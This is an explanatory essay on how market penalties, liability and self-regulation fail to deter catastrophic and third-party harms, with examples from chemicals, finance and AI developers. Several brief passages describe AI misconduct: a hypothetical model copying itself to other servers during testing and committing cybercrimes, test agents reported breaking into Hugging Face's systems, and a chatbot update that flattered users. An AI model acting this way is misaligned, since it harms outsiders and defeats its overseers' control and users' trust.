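# Why market penalties and corporate self-regulation fail to prevent catastrophic and diffuse harms from advanced technology

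## What is supposed to keep dangerous products off the market

Market penalties are the losses a company suffers when its products or actions cause harm. Customers leave, courts award damages, and the owners lose money. Economists and lawyers have long treated these losses as a main reason ordinary products are reasonably safe. It is less clear that they can prevent harms that are very large, that fall on people who never dealt with the company, or that nobody can trace to their source. Chemicals, drugs, aircraft and nuclear power have all raised this problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) now raises it too.

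*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) illustrates how market penalties are meant to work with a hypothetical chainsaw guard that costs $25 and reduces accident losses by $100. A buyer who knows this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the manufacturer fits the guard even if the law doesn't require it. Real buyers know less than that, as Polinsky and Shavell grant, so the market alone tends to leave products less safe than they should be. Lawsuits by injured users can make up some of the difference, and so can a public body that requires a guard on every saw and checks that manufacturers comply.

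Sellers face three pressures to keep their products safe: lost business, court damages and rules enforced by outsiders. For most household goods, these pressures overlap. Partly for this reason, Polinsky and Shavell doubt whether product liability (a manufacturer's duty to compensate customers whom its products injure) is worth having for widely sold goods such as cars and drugs. They argue that buyers and regulators already supply much of the pressure, and that the two sides in a case spend on average more than a dollar in legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

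Suppose a chemical plant explodes next to a town. The people whose houses it wrecks cannot punish the owner by shopping elsewhere, because they never bought anything from the plant. Its customers received the chemicals they paid for and may have no complaint. Polinsky and Shavell use this example, along with fishermen harmed by an oil spill. They are less sceptical of making a firm pay damages when it hurts strangers, because market forces do not penalise it for that harm. But the explosion may cost more than the owner has. Preventing such harm therefore depends mostly on the outside rule, which is the core of the argument that market penalties fail here.

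Self-regulation means safety rules that a company or an industry writes, monitors and enforces on itself. It is not quite a fourth force, because although an industry body can expel a member that breaks its code, companies usually adopt a code because they fear losing customers, being sued or getting a stricter regulator. Self-regulation can be faster, cheaper and more flexible than government rules, and the people who write the rules know the technology. But it also puts a company in charge of finding its own faults, and a company that finds one nobody else has noticed may do better in the short run by keeping quiet. Self-regulation is therefore likely to be weak wherever the outside pressures are weak, unless managers care about safety for its own sake. Some arrangements combine self-regulation with a partly outside check. American brokerage firms, for instance, answer to a private regulatory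 body that a government agency supervises.

### Harm to people outside the deal

The chainsaw and the chemical plant differ in who is harmed by carelessness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. *Legal Theory*, an introductory text, gives the example of a property owner who could fit a spark-catching device for $80. Without it, there is a 1% chance of a calamity that costs a neighbour $10,000, an expected loss of $100. The device is worth buying, but an owner who does not have to pay for the neighbour's loss saves $80 by doing without it. This is a market failure, in which buyers and sellers acting in their own interest produce a worse result for society than they could have.

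The neighbour could offer to pay for the device. Shavell (2005) allows for such bargains in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law. In his example, someone facing $1,000 of pollution damage might well pay a factory to install a $100 smoke scrubber. Such a bargain is plausible between two neighbours, but a town beside a chemical plant would first have to learn how dangerous the plant is, and then thousands of households would have to agree on how to split the bill.

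Third-party harm here means harm to people who are not customers, suppliers or investors of the company that causes it. The size and timing of the harm also matter. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts accidents on a grid by whether they harm customers or third parties and by the scale of the harm. A power tool that lacks a safety feature hurts one customer at a time, while a manufacturing defect in an airliner can kill everyone on board. A waste site that regularly leaks small amounts of toxin harms third parties gradually, while a nuclear meltdown harms them all at once. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insuring such risks, places AI on the same grid. Faulty advice from a model may do a user minor harm. In the opposite corner, where third parties suffer large-scale harm, a model might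 copy itself to other servers during testing and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Trout calls an accident catastrophic if it is infrequent, acute and costs more than $100 million. When considering penalties, it is more useful to compare the harm with the company's assets, because a $100 million loss would bankrupt a small chemical firm, but a very large one could pay it and stay in business. Here, catastrophic harm means a rare, sudden harm that may cost more than everything the responsible company owns. Diffuse harm is large in total but is small for each victim, delayed, or hard to trace to its source. The leaking waste site is a typical case if it leaks for long enough.

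### A model of precaution

How much safety is enough? Shavell works with a simple model that has become standard. Let x be what a company spends on care, and p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending. The chance falls as x rises, but each further dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. Let H be the total harm that an accident would do, to everybody. Society does best at the level of care that minimises

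x + p(x)H,

the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. At that point one more dollar of care would save just a dollar of expected harm. Some risk usually remains, because removing the last of it would cost more than it is worth.

The company faces a different sum. It minimises

x + p(x)L,

where L is its expected penalty, the amount its owners can expect to lose if the accident happens. When L equals H, the two sums are the same and the company chooses the level of care that is best for society, purely out of self-interest. When L is smaller, it chooses less.

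In this invented example, an explosion at the chemical plant would do $1 billion of harm, and the owner can choose among four levels of yearly spending on safety. The last three columns give yearly spending plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars, for three values of L.

| Spending on care | Yearly chance of explosion | Total if L = $1 billion (equal to H) | Total if L = $400 million | Total if L = $100 million |
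|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1% | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.3% | 12 | 10.2 | 9.3 |

An owner who stands to lose the full $1 billion spends $5 million a year, since that row has the lowest total. With $400 million at stake, the cheapest choice is $2 million, which makes an explosion twice as likely. With $100 million at stake, the owner spends nothing. In each case the owner knows the risk and makes no mistake. A penalty can also be too high. An owner who stood to lose $3 billion would spend $9 million, which is more than the harm justifies.

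These results assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever its activity causes harm. Courts mostly apply the negligence rule instead and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under negligence, a company pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. Shavell shows that both rules lead to the right level of care if damages equal the harm and the court sets the standard correctly, but under negligence damages can fall further below the harm before care drops. Suppose the standard requires spending $5 million on care. An owner who meets it owes nothing, while falling short costs at least $6 million if L is $400 million. The owner therefore meets the standard, even though L is less than half of H. If L is $100 million, falling short costs only $2 million, and the owner goes back to spending nothing.

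The negligence rule requires a court to work out what the right level of care would have been, which nobody may know for a new technology. The rule also does little to limit how much of a risky activity people do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxi drivers who drive with due care but still occasionally hit a pedestrian. Since careful drivers owe nothing, fares do not include the cost of those accidents, so passengers take more rides than they would if fares did, and more pedestrians get hurt. Strict liability would raise fares and reduce the number of rides.

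### The expected penalty

L can fall short of H in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart. The formula below is a simplification made here for that purpose:

L = q × min(A, R + D)

Here q is the chance that the harm is traced to the company and the company has to answer for it. R is the profit from lost business, and D is damages and fines. A is the most the owners can lose, and "min" means that they lose either the bill or A, whichever is smaller. These terms leave out the chance of the accident itself because p(x) already accounts for it.

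For the chainsaw, L can come close to H because A is normally far larger than any one claim, the victim knows which saw did the damage, and both lost sales and lawsuits are possible. For the chemical plant, suppose that no customers leave (R is zero), a court would award the full $1 billion, the owners have $500 million at stake, and there is an 80% chance that they would be held responsible for the explosion. Then L is 0.8 × $500 million, or $400 million, and the owners pick the $2 million row of the table.

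Two of these gaps are familiar in the literature. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that liability alone does not reduce risk enough, because injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. The textbook remedy for escape is to raise the damages. If a company is held liable for only one harm in four, a court can make it pay four times the harm when it is caught, so that its expected payment equals the harm. But this works only if the company can pay the larger sum. The plant's owners would have to face damages of $1.25 billion to make up for the 20% chance of escape, and since they have only $500 million to lose, the extra damages would not change their behaviour.

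The section on lost sales and reputation covers R, the section on damages larger than the company can pay covers D and A, and the section on widely spread, delayed or untraceable harms covers q. All of this assumes that a company's decision-makers respond to L, and they may not. Trout lists overconfidence, competitive pressure, financial distress and the hope of a government bailout among the things that distort how much care a firm takes. The section on competition and managers' incentives examines that assumption. The two sections after it cover how companies have behaved when they policed themselves, first in older industries and then in AI.

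The formula is rough in other ways. R leaves out the rewards customers can give a safe product before anything goes wrong. Customers can also punish a company for a fault its product may not have had. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although Polinsky and Shavell note later evidence that the cars might have had no mechanical problem.

### Penalties after harm and checks before release

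Everything in L arrives after the accident, so it prevents harm only when somebody expects it and takes care beforehand. An outside check (a test, approval, audit or inspection by a body the company does not control) can come before the accident. Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that authorities ordinarily judge compliance with a regulation whether or not any harm has occurred, while courts judge negligence only once it has.

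As the title suggests, he counts this in favour of negligence. A court costs nothing in the years when nothing explodes, whereas an inspector draws a salary every year. The saving is largest when accidents are rare, which might seem to make lawsuits the natural tool for catastrophes. But rare catastrophes are also the cases in which the bill is most likely to exceed A. An inspector who finds a corroded valve can shut the plant until the owner replaces it, and it makes no difference whether the owner could have paid for the explosion. (Some threat still has to stand behind the order. Shavell points out that where companies cannot pay, regulation may have to rely on criminal penalties.)

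The weakness of a check before release is that the regulator must estimate in advance what precautions cost and how well they work. Under strict liability, a court needs to measure only the harm that happened, and the company, which knows its own plant, decides which precautions are worth buying. In the example, a regulator who cannot fill in the second column of the table cannot know that $5 million is the right amount to demand. In Shavell's 1984 model, regulation alone therefore also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, and combining it with liability is generally better than relying on either.

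*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) reduces the choice between the two to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The chemical plant owners' limited means and their chance of escaping a suit favour inspection, while their better knowledge of the plant and the yearly cost of inspectors count against it. The section on approval, licensing and inspection covers how much inspectors find out in practice and what that costs.

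## Lost sales and reputation: who is protected and who is not

R, the profit a company loses when people stop dealing with it, is the one part of the expected penalty that needs neither a court nor a regulator. Most of it comes from customers, though investors who demand a higher return and suppliers who tighten their terms add to it. All of them act on what they know, so the $25 chainsaw guard sells only because buyers know that it prevents $100 of accident losses. If they thought it saved only $10, a maker who fitted the guard and raised the price would lose customers to a rival who left it off.

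Safety can also attract customers before anyone gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of Cirrus Design, which became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes in large part because it equipped its small planes with a parachute for the whole aircraft. Volvo can charge more for its cars, apparently because they do well in crash tests. But buyers reward perceived safety, which may differ from actual safety. In a survey that Polinsky and Shavell cite, 43% of respondents thought bottled water was safer than tap water, and 3% thought the reverse. A year's supply of bottled water cost over $400, compared with 51 cents for tap water.

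### When buyers notice

Once a danger makes the news, the losses can be severe. The cases below all come from Polinsky and Shavell.

| Product | What buyers learned | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol painkillers, 1982 | Seven people died after taking contaminated capsules | Market share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Odwalla juices, 1996 | *E. coli* bacteria killed one person and made sixty ill | Sales fell by 90% |
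| Audi cars, 1985–88 | Reports of sudden acceleration | US sales fell by 69% |
| Suzuki Samurai, 1988 | *Consumer Reports* called the car unsafe to drive | Sales fell by 63% |
| Firestone tyres | The maker recalled them | Worldwide sales fell by 50% |
| Perrier water, UK | Benzene contamination | Market share fell from 32% to 17% in a month |
| Gerber baby food, 1986 | Bits of glass in jars of peaches | Market share fell from 72% to 52% |
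| Guidant defibrillators | Product recalls | Sales fell by 19% |

Polinsky and Shavell picked these cases because sales fell, so the list shows how large R can be, but not how often companies that hurt their customers suffer it. The losses also don't match the danger very closely. Audi lost sales even though its cars may have had no fault, while Guidant, whose devices are supposed to save patients from fatal heart rhythms, lost less than a fifth of its sales. This may be partly because people misjudge risks. Polinsky and Shavell cite research in which consumers overestimated unlikely product risks and underestimated likely ones, so a rare but frightening fault may cost a company more than a common one that attracts less attention.

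R also differs from the fall in sales, because it is the profit owners lose while sales are down, plus the cost of winning customers back. Johnson & Johnson introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol, and Tylenol's market share was back up to 24% before the end of 1982. If a company with $1 billion in yearly sales earns 20 cents on each dollar and loses half its sales for a year, R is roughly $100 million, and more if it has to keep paying for idle factories.

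Buyers reacted in these cases because the harm (or the scare) was vivid and easy to pin on one brand. Polinsky and Shavell expect sales to fall modestly, or not at all, when losses are small or infrequent, hard to trace to a product, delayed by many years, or concealed. The number of buyers also matters. A fault in a popular drug or car could affect tens of thousands of people, so reporters and regulators have good reason to look for it, and a large company with several product lines has more to lose. A faulty space heater from a small local manufacturer might get a brief mention in the press at best. These are only tendencies, as customers of even a small neighbourhood restaurant soon hear from each other if the food makes them ill.

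### Whether lawsuits add anything

Polinsky and Shavell doubt the value of product liability partly because lawsuits multiplied in some industries without any visible gain in safety. Makers of small private aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate, which had been falling for years, fell more slowly after claims rose sharply. Makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of 2 suits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, yet the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

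John Graham, whose work on cars Polinsky and Shavell also use, found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also looked closely at five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode. He thought the manufacturers responded mainly to pressure from regulators and to worries about their reputation with consumers. Ford even modified older Pintos that a new federal rule did not cover, although people might have taken the repair as an admission of guilt. That risk would have given a company that feared only lawsuits a reason to leave those cars alone.

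*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky's reply from the same year, calls this evidence scant. Its most damaging objection is that none of the industry studies shows how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all, a policy Polinsky and Shavell are prepared to consider for some widely sold goods. American courts had long made manufacturers pay for negligence, and from the 1960s they also made them pay for defects without proof of carelessness. The studies test whether that change made products safer.

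Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that aircraft and vaccines are representative of products like toasters and toys. Much of the technology that keeps a plane flying also protects its passengers, so a manufacturer would work on it anyway, and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs to choose from. They point out that Graham himself thought liability had contributed to most of the improvements in cars he studied and had sometimes brought them sooner.

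Goldberg and Zipursky also criticise the evidence from sales figures. Somebody had tampered with the Tylenol capsules, so buyers were reacting to a crime and not obviously to an unsafe product. Customers can leave only after they learn of a danger. Goldberg and Zipursky estimate that defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall, and the 50% fall in sales came after those deaths.

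Their objection to the studies seems right, but it means only that we don't know whether lawsuits work. Their best contrary evidence is a set of interviews from 1983, in which George Eads and Peter Reuter found that executives of large firms gave liability more weight in design decisions than regulation or reputation. Even those executives often couldn't tell from the verdicts what to change. Polinsky and Shavell left such interviews out because interviews don't measure accidents.

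A more important point for R is that lawsuits produce news, as Goldberg and Zipursky argue and Polinsky and Shavell partly grant. Reporters may learn of a drug's side effects only because a patient sued, and customers may leave only because they read the report. The formula for L adds R and D (damages and fines) as if they were separate, but they are linked, because customers are less likely to hear that anything went wrong when victims have no case they can bring to court.

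### Measuring a lost reputation

All of this concerns harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish it from harm to other people with the example of a pizza parlour, which will lose trade if its pizzas give people food poisoning but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. The same reasoning applies to an oil company whose tanker runs aground. Exxon reported revenue of $22.2 billion in the first quarter of 1989, when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and $23.6 billion in the second.

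Exxon's figures cover one company over two quarters, and an oil company's revenue moves with the price of oil, so Exxon might have earned still more without the spill. Measuring what an incident costs a company requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which economists usually make with an event study. They compare how far the company's share price falls when news of misconduct comes out with how it would normally have moved that day. Because a share price reflects the profits investors expect in future, the difference is an estimate of the total cost of the news to the owners.

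The calculation begins with the abnormal return, the part of a day's price change that the wider market does not explain:

abnormal return = r − (α + βm)

Here r is the return on the company's shares that day and m is the return on the whole market. The constants α and β describe how the shares usually move with the market, and researchers estimate them from trading before the news, often over about a year. They then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react.

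Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its shares usually move by 1.2% for every 1% move in the market (β is 1.2 and α is zero). A regulator announces that the company misled its customers and must pay $40 million. The market falls by 0.5% that day, which would normally take the shares down by 0.6%, but they fall by 3.6%. The abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $300 million. Subtracting the $40 million leaves $260 million, which economists call the reputational loss.

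The remainder contains whatever the researchers did not subtract. If investors expect future lawsuits, the expected damages will look like lost reputation unless the researchers estimate them separately. If the company had to give up a profitable but forbidden line of business, that lost profit is also counted as lost reputation. The method also relies on investors to forecast correctly within days, so it would miss a boycott that surprised them a year later. It works only for companies listed on an exchange.

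### Fraud, pollution and financial misconduct

A company that falsifies its accounts hurts its own investors, who pay too much for their shares. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 American enforcement actions for this offence that began between 1978 and 2002. A typical case lasted over four years, so they added up the abnormal returns on the days when news of the case came out. The companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value.

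Part of that loss was a correction, because the shares had never been worth what the false accounts implied. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted both this correction and the legal penalties to estimate the reputational loss. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, another 36 cents in expected legal penalties, and $2.71 in reputation, over 7.5 times the legal penalty. The reputational loss was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning unwritten understandings with the people they deal with, as one would expect if it came from broken trust.

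These figures cover only companies that were caught. Karpoff and colleagues had no solid information on how many others falsified their accounts undetected, so the study measures the loss after detection and leaves q, the chance of being held responsible, largely unknown.

The results for pollution are very different. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) examined 283 cases from 1980 to 1991 in which listed American companies faced investigations, accusations or settlements. In one, residents of eastern Oklahoma sued the energy company Kerr-McGee after a storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over the area. Share prices fell by an average of 1.58% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.92% when the first report was of a charge or a lawsuit.

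Those falls were about as large as the legal bills. The average fine or damage award was $9.43 million (median $600,000), and the average cost of clean-up or forced compliance was $59.97 million (median $8 million). A few very large cases raise both averages. Investors therefore valued the companies lower because of what courts and agencies would make them pay. In the formula, D was substantial and R was close to zero.

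Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly reached the same conclusion in a 2005 study of violations from the 1980s and 1990s. Brady, Evans and Wehrly repeated that study in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019) and confirmed that share prices fell but the reputational loss was statistically insignificant. They then applied the method to more recent violations and again found no significant reputational loss on average. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check is not fully independent. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases. Average legal penalties, which do work against polluters, had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

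Besides having different victims, fraud and pollution involve different laws and industries. Fraud also usually means that managers lied, whereas a spill may result only from an old tank. A fairer test would compare harm to customers with harm to strangers under the same regulator. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) comes close to this, using British cases from 2001 to 2011.

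The British rules of that time suited an event study unusually well. The Financial Services Authority, then the country's financial regulator, generally kept an investigation secret until it had finished, and then announced the offence and the penalty together. Shareholders hardly ever brought private lawsuits. Investors therefore learned nearly everything on one day, and Armour and colleagues did not have to guess what further payments the market expected. They started with 341 announcements by the regulator and the London Stock Exchange, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was uncertain or something else had affected the share price, which left 40.

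In 26 of the 40 cases the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products or by delaying news that shareholders were entitled to. Share prices fell by an average of 2.62% over the three days around the announcements. In the other 14 cases the company had wronged third parties, and share prices rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across all 40 cases the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines and compensation, and all of it came from the cases where the victims were customers or investors.

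There were only 14 third-party cases. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, so a true average loss of about 2% would still fit the data, although the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Eleven of the 14 offences were failures to report transactions or to follow rules against money laundering, where it is hard to identify a victim. Investors may not have reacted because these offences looked minor. But the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the financial penalty, which the regulator was supposed to base on how serious the offence was.

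In the pollution studies, contaminated rivers and radioactive gas had real victims, but the reputational loss was still negligible. The British study compares the two groups of victims under one set of rules, which the pollution studies cannot do. Together, the studies make a fairly strong case that R depends on who gets hurt.

The likely reason, as with the chemical plant, is that the victims aren't customers and so can't take their business elsewhere. In their 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues give the similar example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and harms fishermen downstream. Customers who have been cheated expect to be cheated again, so they leave or insist on a lower price. But a customer who reads about the fishermen learns nothing new about the metal parts the company plates.

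Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers or investors, because the market adds no penalty of its own when third parties are harmed. British regulators were not doing enough to set fines this way at the time of the study. However, Armour and his colleagues note that later fines on banks for misconduct in interest-rate and currency markets were far larger than the earlier ones.

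### Boycotts, resignations and worried neighbours

Some customers and employees do care about strangers. Karpoff and colleagues set out the arguments for expecting a reputational penalty even when a company harms only outsiders. Consumers may boycott a polluter, and staff or suppliers may want better terms before they will work with it. A waste-incineration company that breaks environmental rules may find it harder to get a site for its next plant, because people living nearby have heard about the violations. If a company falsifies its discharge records, customers may suspect that it has falsified other things too.

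The last of these is less of an exception than it looks, because customers who infer from a spill that the company is careless with its products are protecting themselves, which is how R normally works. They treat the harm to outsiders as evidence about their own risk, and the strength of that evidence varies. A leaking storage tank at a food company might well alarm people who eat its food, but a leak at an electroplating works is weak evidence about the quality of its plating.

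Boycotting a company for the sake of strangers takes more sacrifice. Each customer who switches has to accept a more expensive or less convenient product, while any benefit goes to somebody else and depends on thousands of other customers switching too. Customers also need to know the brand and have an alternative. Drivers can go to a different petrol station, but hardly anyone knows which company plated the metal in their car. The pollution studies report averages, so they do not rule out costly boycotts in individual cases. But if such boycotts were common and investors expected them, the average share price should have fallen by clearly more than the legal penalties.

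Staff have more influence over a company when their skills are scarce. An engineer who resigns over a danger to the public can set the company's work back by months, and one who stays may ask for changes as a condition of staying. But resignations can also make a company less careful, because the people who leave are likely to be those who worried most. Neighbours can block a site only if the company needs one near them and a public authority listens to their objections, in which case an outside body is helping to restrain the company.

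The exceptions to this rule depend on conditions that a company's victims mostly do not control. A company may well fear a boycott, but on this evidence investors and legislators have little reason to expect that fear to improve safety by more than a small amount.

### OpenAI's users and OpenAI's outsiders

The difference between customers and strangers also appears in AI. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Because they used the product themselves, they noticed the fault quickly, knew which company was responsible and could switch to another chatbot. Going back to an older version also cost far less than redesigning a fuel tank, so even a modest threat to sales could have been enough to prompt the withdrawal.

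In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (the section on voluntary safety commitments covers this incident and OpenAI's response). The break-in did not make ChatGPT any worse for somebody who uses it to draft letters. Businesses had more reason to worry, because an agent that breaks into an outsider's servers might also misbehave on a customer's. OpenAI could therefore lose sales even when the people harmed are not its customers.

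The reported revenue gives no sign that it did. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) reported a figure close to $70 billion at the end of September.

This comparison does not establish causation. The revenue figures come from unnamed sources, and the two reports may have measured revenue differently. Sales might have grown faster without the break-in, and customers on long contracts may not yet have been able to leave. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, so nobody could run an event study to separate the effect of the incident from everything else that happened that summer. If the figures are roughly right, sales did not collapse as Tylenol's and Odwalla's did, which is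 consistent with the pollution studies.

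## Damages larger than the company can pay

When a company harms strangers and keeps its customers, almost the whole penalty has to come from damages and fines. A court can order a company to pay more than it has, but nobody can collect the difference. The most shareholders can lose is the value of their shares, A, because the law does not let creditors take their other property.

A judgment-proof company cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it. Trout points out that a big enough accident makes even a rich company judgment-proof, just like an uninsured driver with an old car and no savings.

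### An $800 billion company and a $5 trillion attack

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes a hypothetical from Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy. Someone uses a model from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, to carry out a cyberattack that causes $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so the lawsuits would bankrupt it long before they compensated the victims. Ball concludes that a company has little incentive to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention costs real money today.

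Suppose the yearly chance of this attack is 1% and a precaution would halve it. Both figures are invented to illustrate how far apart the two points of view are.

| | Society | The owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $5 trillion | $800 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 1% chance | $50 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 0.5% chance | $25 billion | $4 billion |
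| Yearly value of the precaution | $25 billion | $4 billion |

The owners buy the precaution if it costs $3 billion a year but skip it if it costs $10 billion, although society would come out $15 billion ahead. They skip any precaution that costs between $4 billion and $25 billion a year, even though society would benefit from it.

Baker objects that "little incentive" is too strong, since a company that could lose everything still has a great deal at stake. In his own example, the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, which gives society an expected loss of $500 million. He puts the most the company can lose at $400 billion, so its expected loss is $40 million. He calculates that if each extra dollar of safety spending removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, the company would spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The company would spend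 more than a third of the right amount even though it bears only 8% of the loss, but spending the other $22 million would reduce society's expected damage from over $100 million to less than $9 million.

Baker chose $400 billion because much of a company's market value is goodwill, which would disappear in a crisis, so damages of half the company's value might already bankrupt it. That is a sensible estimate of what the victims could collect, but the owners would lose the whole $800 billion, and their loss is what affects how careful they are.

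Both ceilings move with the stock market. By October 2026 Anthropic was expected to list its shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). At that value the precaution would be worth $10 billion a year to the owners, and they would skip fewer of the precautions society wants. But a company's value could fall before the attack, or because of it, and the damage could exceed $5 trillion. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, as Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, and an engineered virus might be worse.

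Most accidents are nowhere near this size. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives costs for a data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax that add up to roughly $2 billion in immediate expenses, settlements and compulsory security improvements. The attack Ball describes would cost about 2,500 times as much. An $800 billion developer could pay for a breach like Equifax's without much trouble, and would be judgment-proof only for the largest harms.

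This is also why people who are wary of regulation accept the argument. Dean Ball worked on the US AI Action Plan, and he announced in the 2026 podcast *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from The Cognitive Revolution, that he was going to work for a frontier AI developer. In the May 2026 essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, he worries at length that governments will overreact to AI. He still thinks that markets and liability often handle rare catastrophes badly and that deliberate regulation is often necessary for them.

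### What the simple sum leaves out

Limited assets can make precautions cheaper for a company. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed that when a company spends money on care, it leaves less for victims to claim. Suppose a firm with $100 million faces a 10% chance of a $1 billion accident. If it spends $10 million on safety and the accident happens anyway, its owners lose the remaining $90 million instead of $100 million, so the safety spending cost them nothing extra. On average, the $10 million costs them only $9 million. In theory, such a firm could take too much care. But the percentage discount equals the chance of the accident, and Trout, following Shavell, concludes that it hardly matters for rare catastrophes. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the discount on $10 million is $1,000. The discount also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not to those that make it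 less severe.

A company's wish to survive may matter more. Economists including Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric have studied how the prospect of insolvency changes the care a company takes. If a $500 billion judgment would destroy an $800 billion company, because its staff and customers would leave during the bankruptcy, the owners lose $300 billion more than the harm they caused, so they have reason to be more careful than society needs. Once the harm passes $800 billion, the owners lose less than the harm they caused, so the effect reverses and does nothing about Ball's attack. The effect is also weaker in a company that expects to fail anyway, because it has less to lose. A founder who is attached to the company for reasons other than money may be more careful than the share price would justify, but may also be more optimistic about the risk.

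A huge claim also doesn't always lead to a huge payment. In 2025 authors who accused Anthropic of copying their books illegally sought damages that could have reached trillions of dollars, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest. In Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a lawyer calculated that this was less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation. Settling for far less than the legal maximum is normal, and there may have been good reasons to do so here. But owners who have seen such a settlement will probably not assume that a court would take everything they have.

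They may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout calls this charity hazard. The prospect of a bailout limits what a company can lose, so it reduces A. If Anthropic's owners thought a rescue would leave them with shares worth $200 billion, their maximum loss would be $600 billion, and the precaution in the table would be worth $3 billion to them instead of $4 billion.

A government bailout is plausible. The CNA commentary estimates that about 44% of an investment in an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, and AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026 by the time it appeared. Letting a leading developer collapse might therefore damage many pensions. Friedman, while discussing something else, suggests another reason for a bailout: it may be better to keep a responsible company in business if its failure would interrupt important safety work, or if less scrupulous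 competitors would take over its staff and assets. That could well be right after a disaster, but a developer that can foresee this argument has less reason beforehand to fear being bankrupted by damages.

### Moving the danger into small firms

A company's owners can also limit how much they stand to lose. A large chemical firm can set up a small subsidiary, or hire an independent contractor, to do its most dangerous work. Workers who fall ill decades later may find that the firm they could sue has no money.

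Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this pattern in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They measured how the number of small corporations in American industries changed between 1967 and 1980, when lawsuits over slow-developing diseases were becoming a serious threat, and compared industries by how much their workers were exposed to carcinogens. Small firms had multiplied in the hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

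This is a large effect for a single motive. The study infers the motive from where small firms appeared, but hazardous industries may have split into smaller firms for other reasons, such as cheaper contractors or new technology. The study also doesn't show that the small firms were less careful.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) has a better test, because a change in Texas law altered what small firms stood to lose. Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug their wells when they finish, but a producer that goes bankrupt leaves the bill to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require producers to post a bond, which commits a financial company to pay if the producer does not. Before that, many could pay a small fee instead. Bond issuers can charge more, ask for collateral or refuse if they expect a producer to default, so the requirement works much like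 compulsory insurance.

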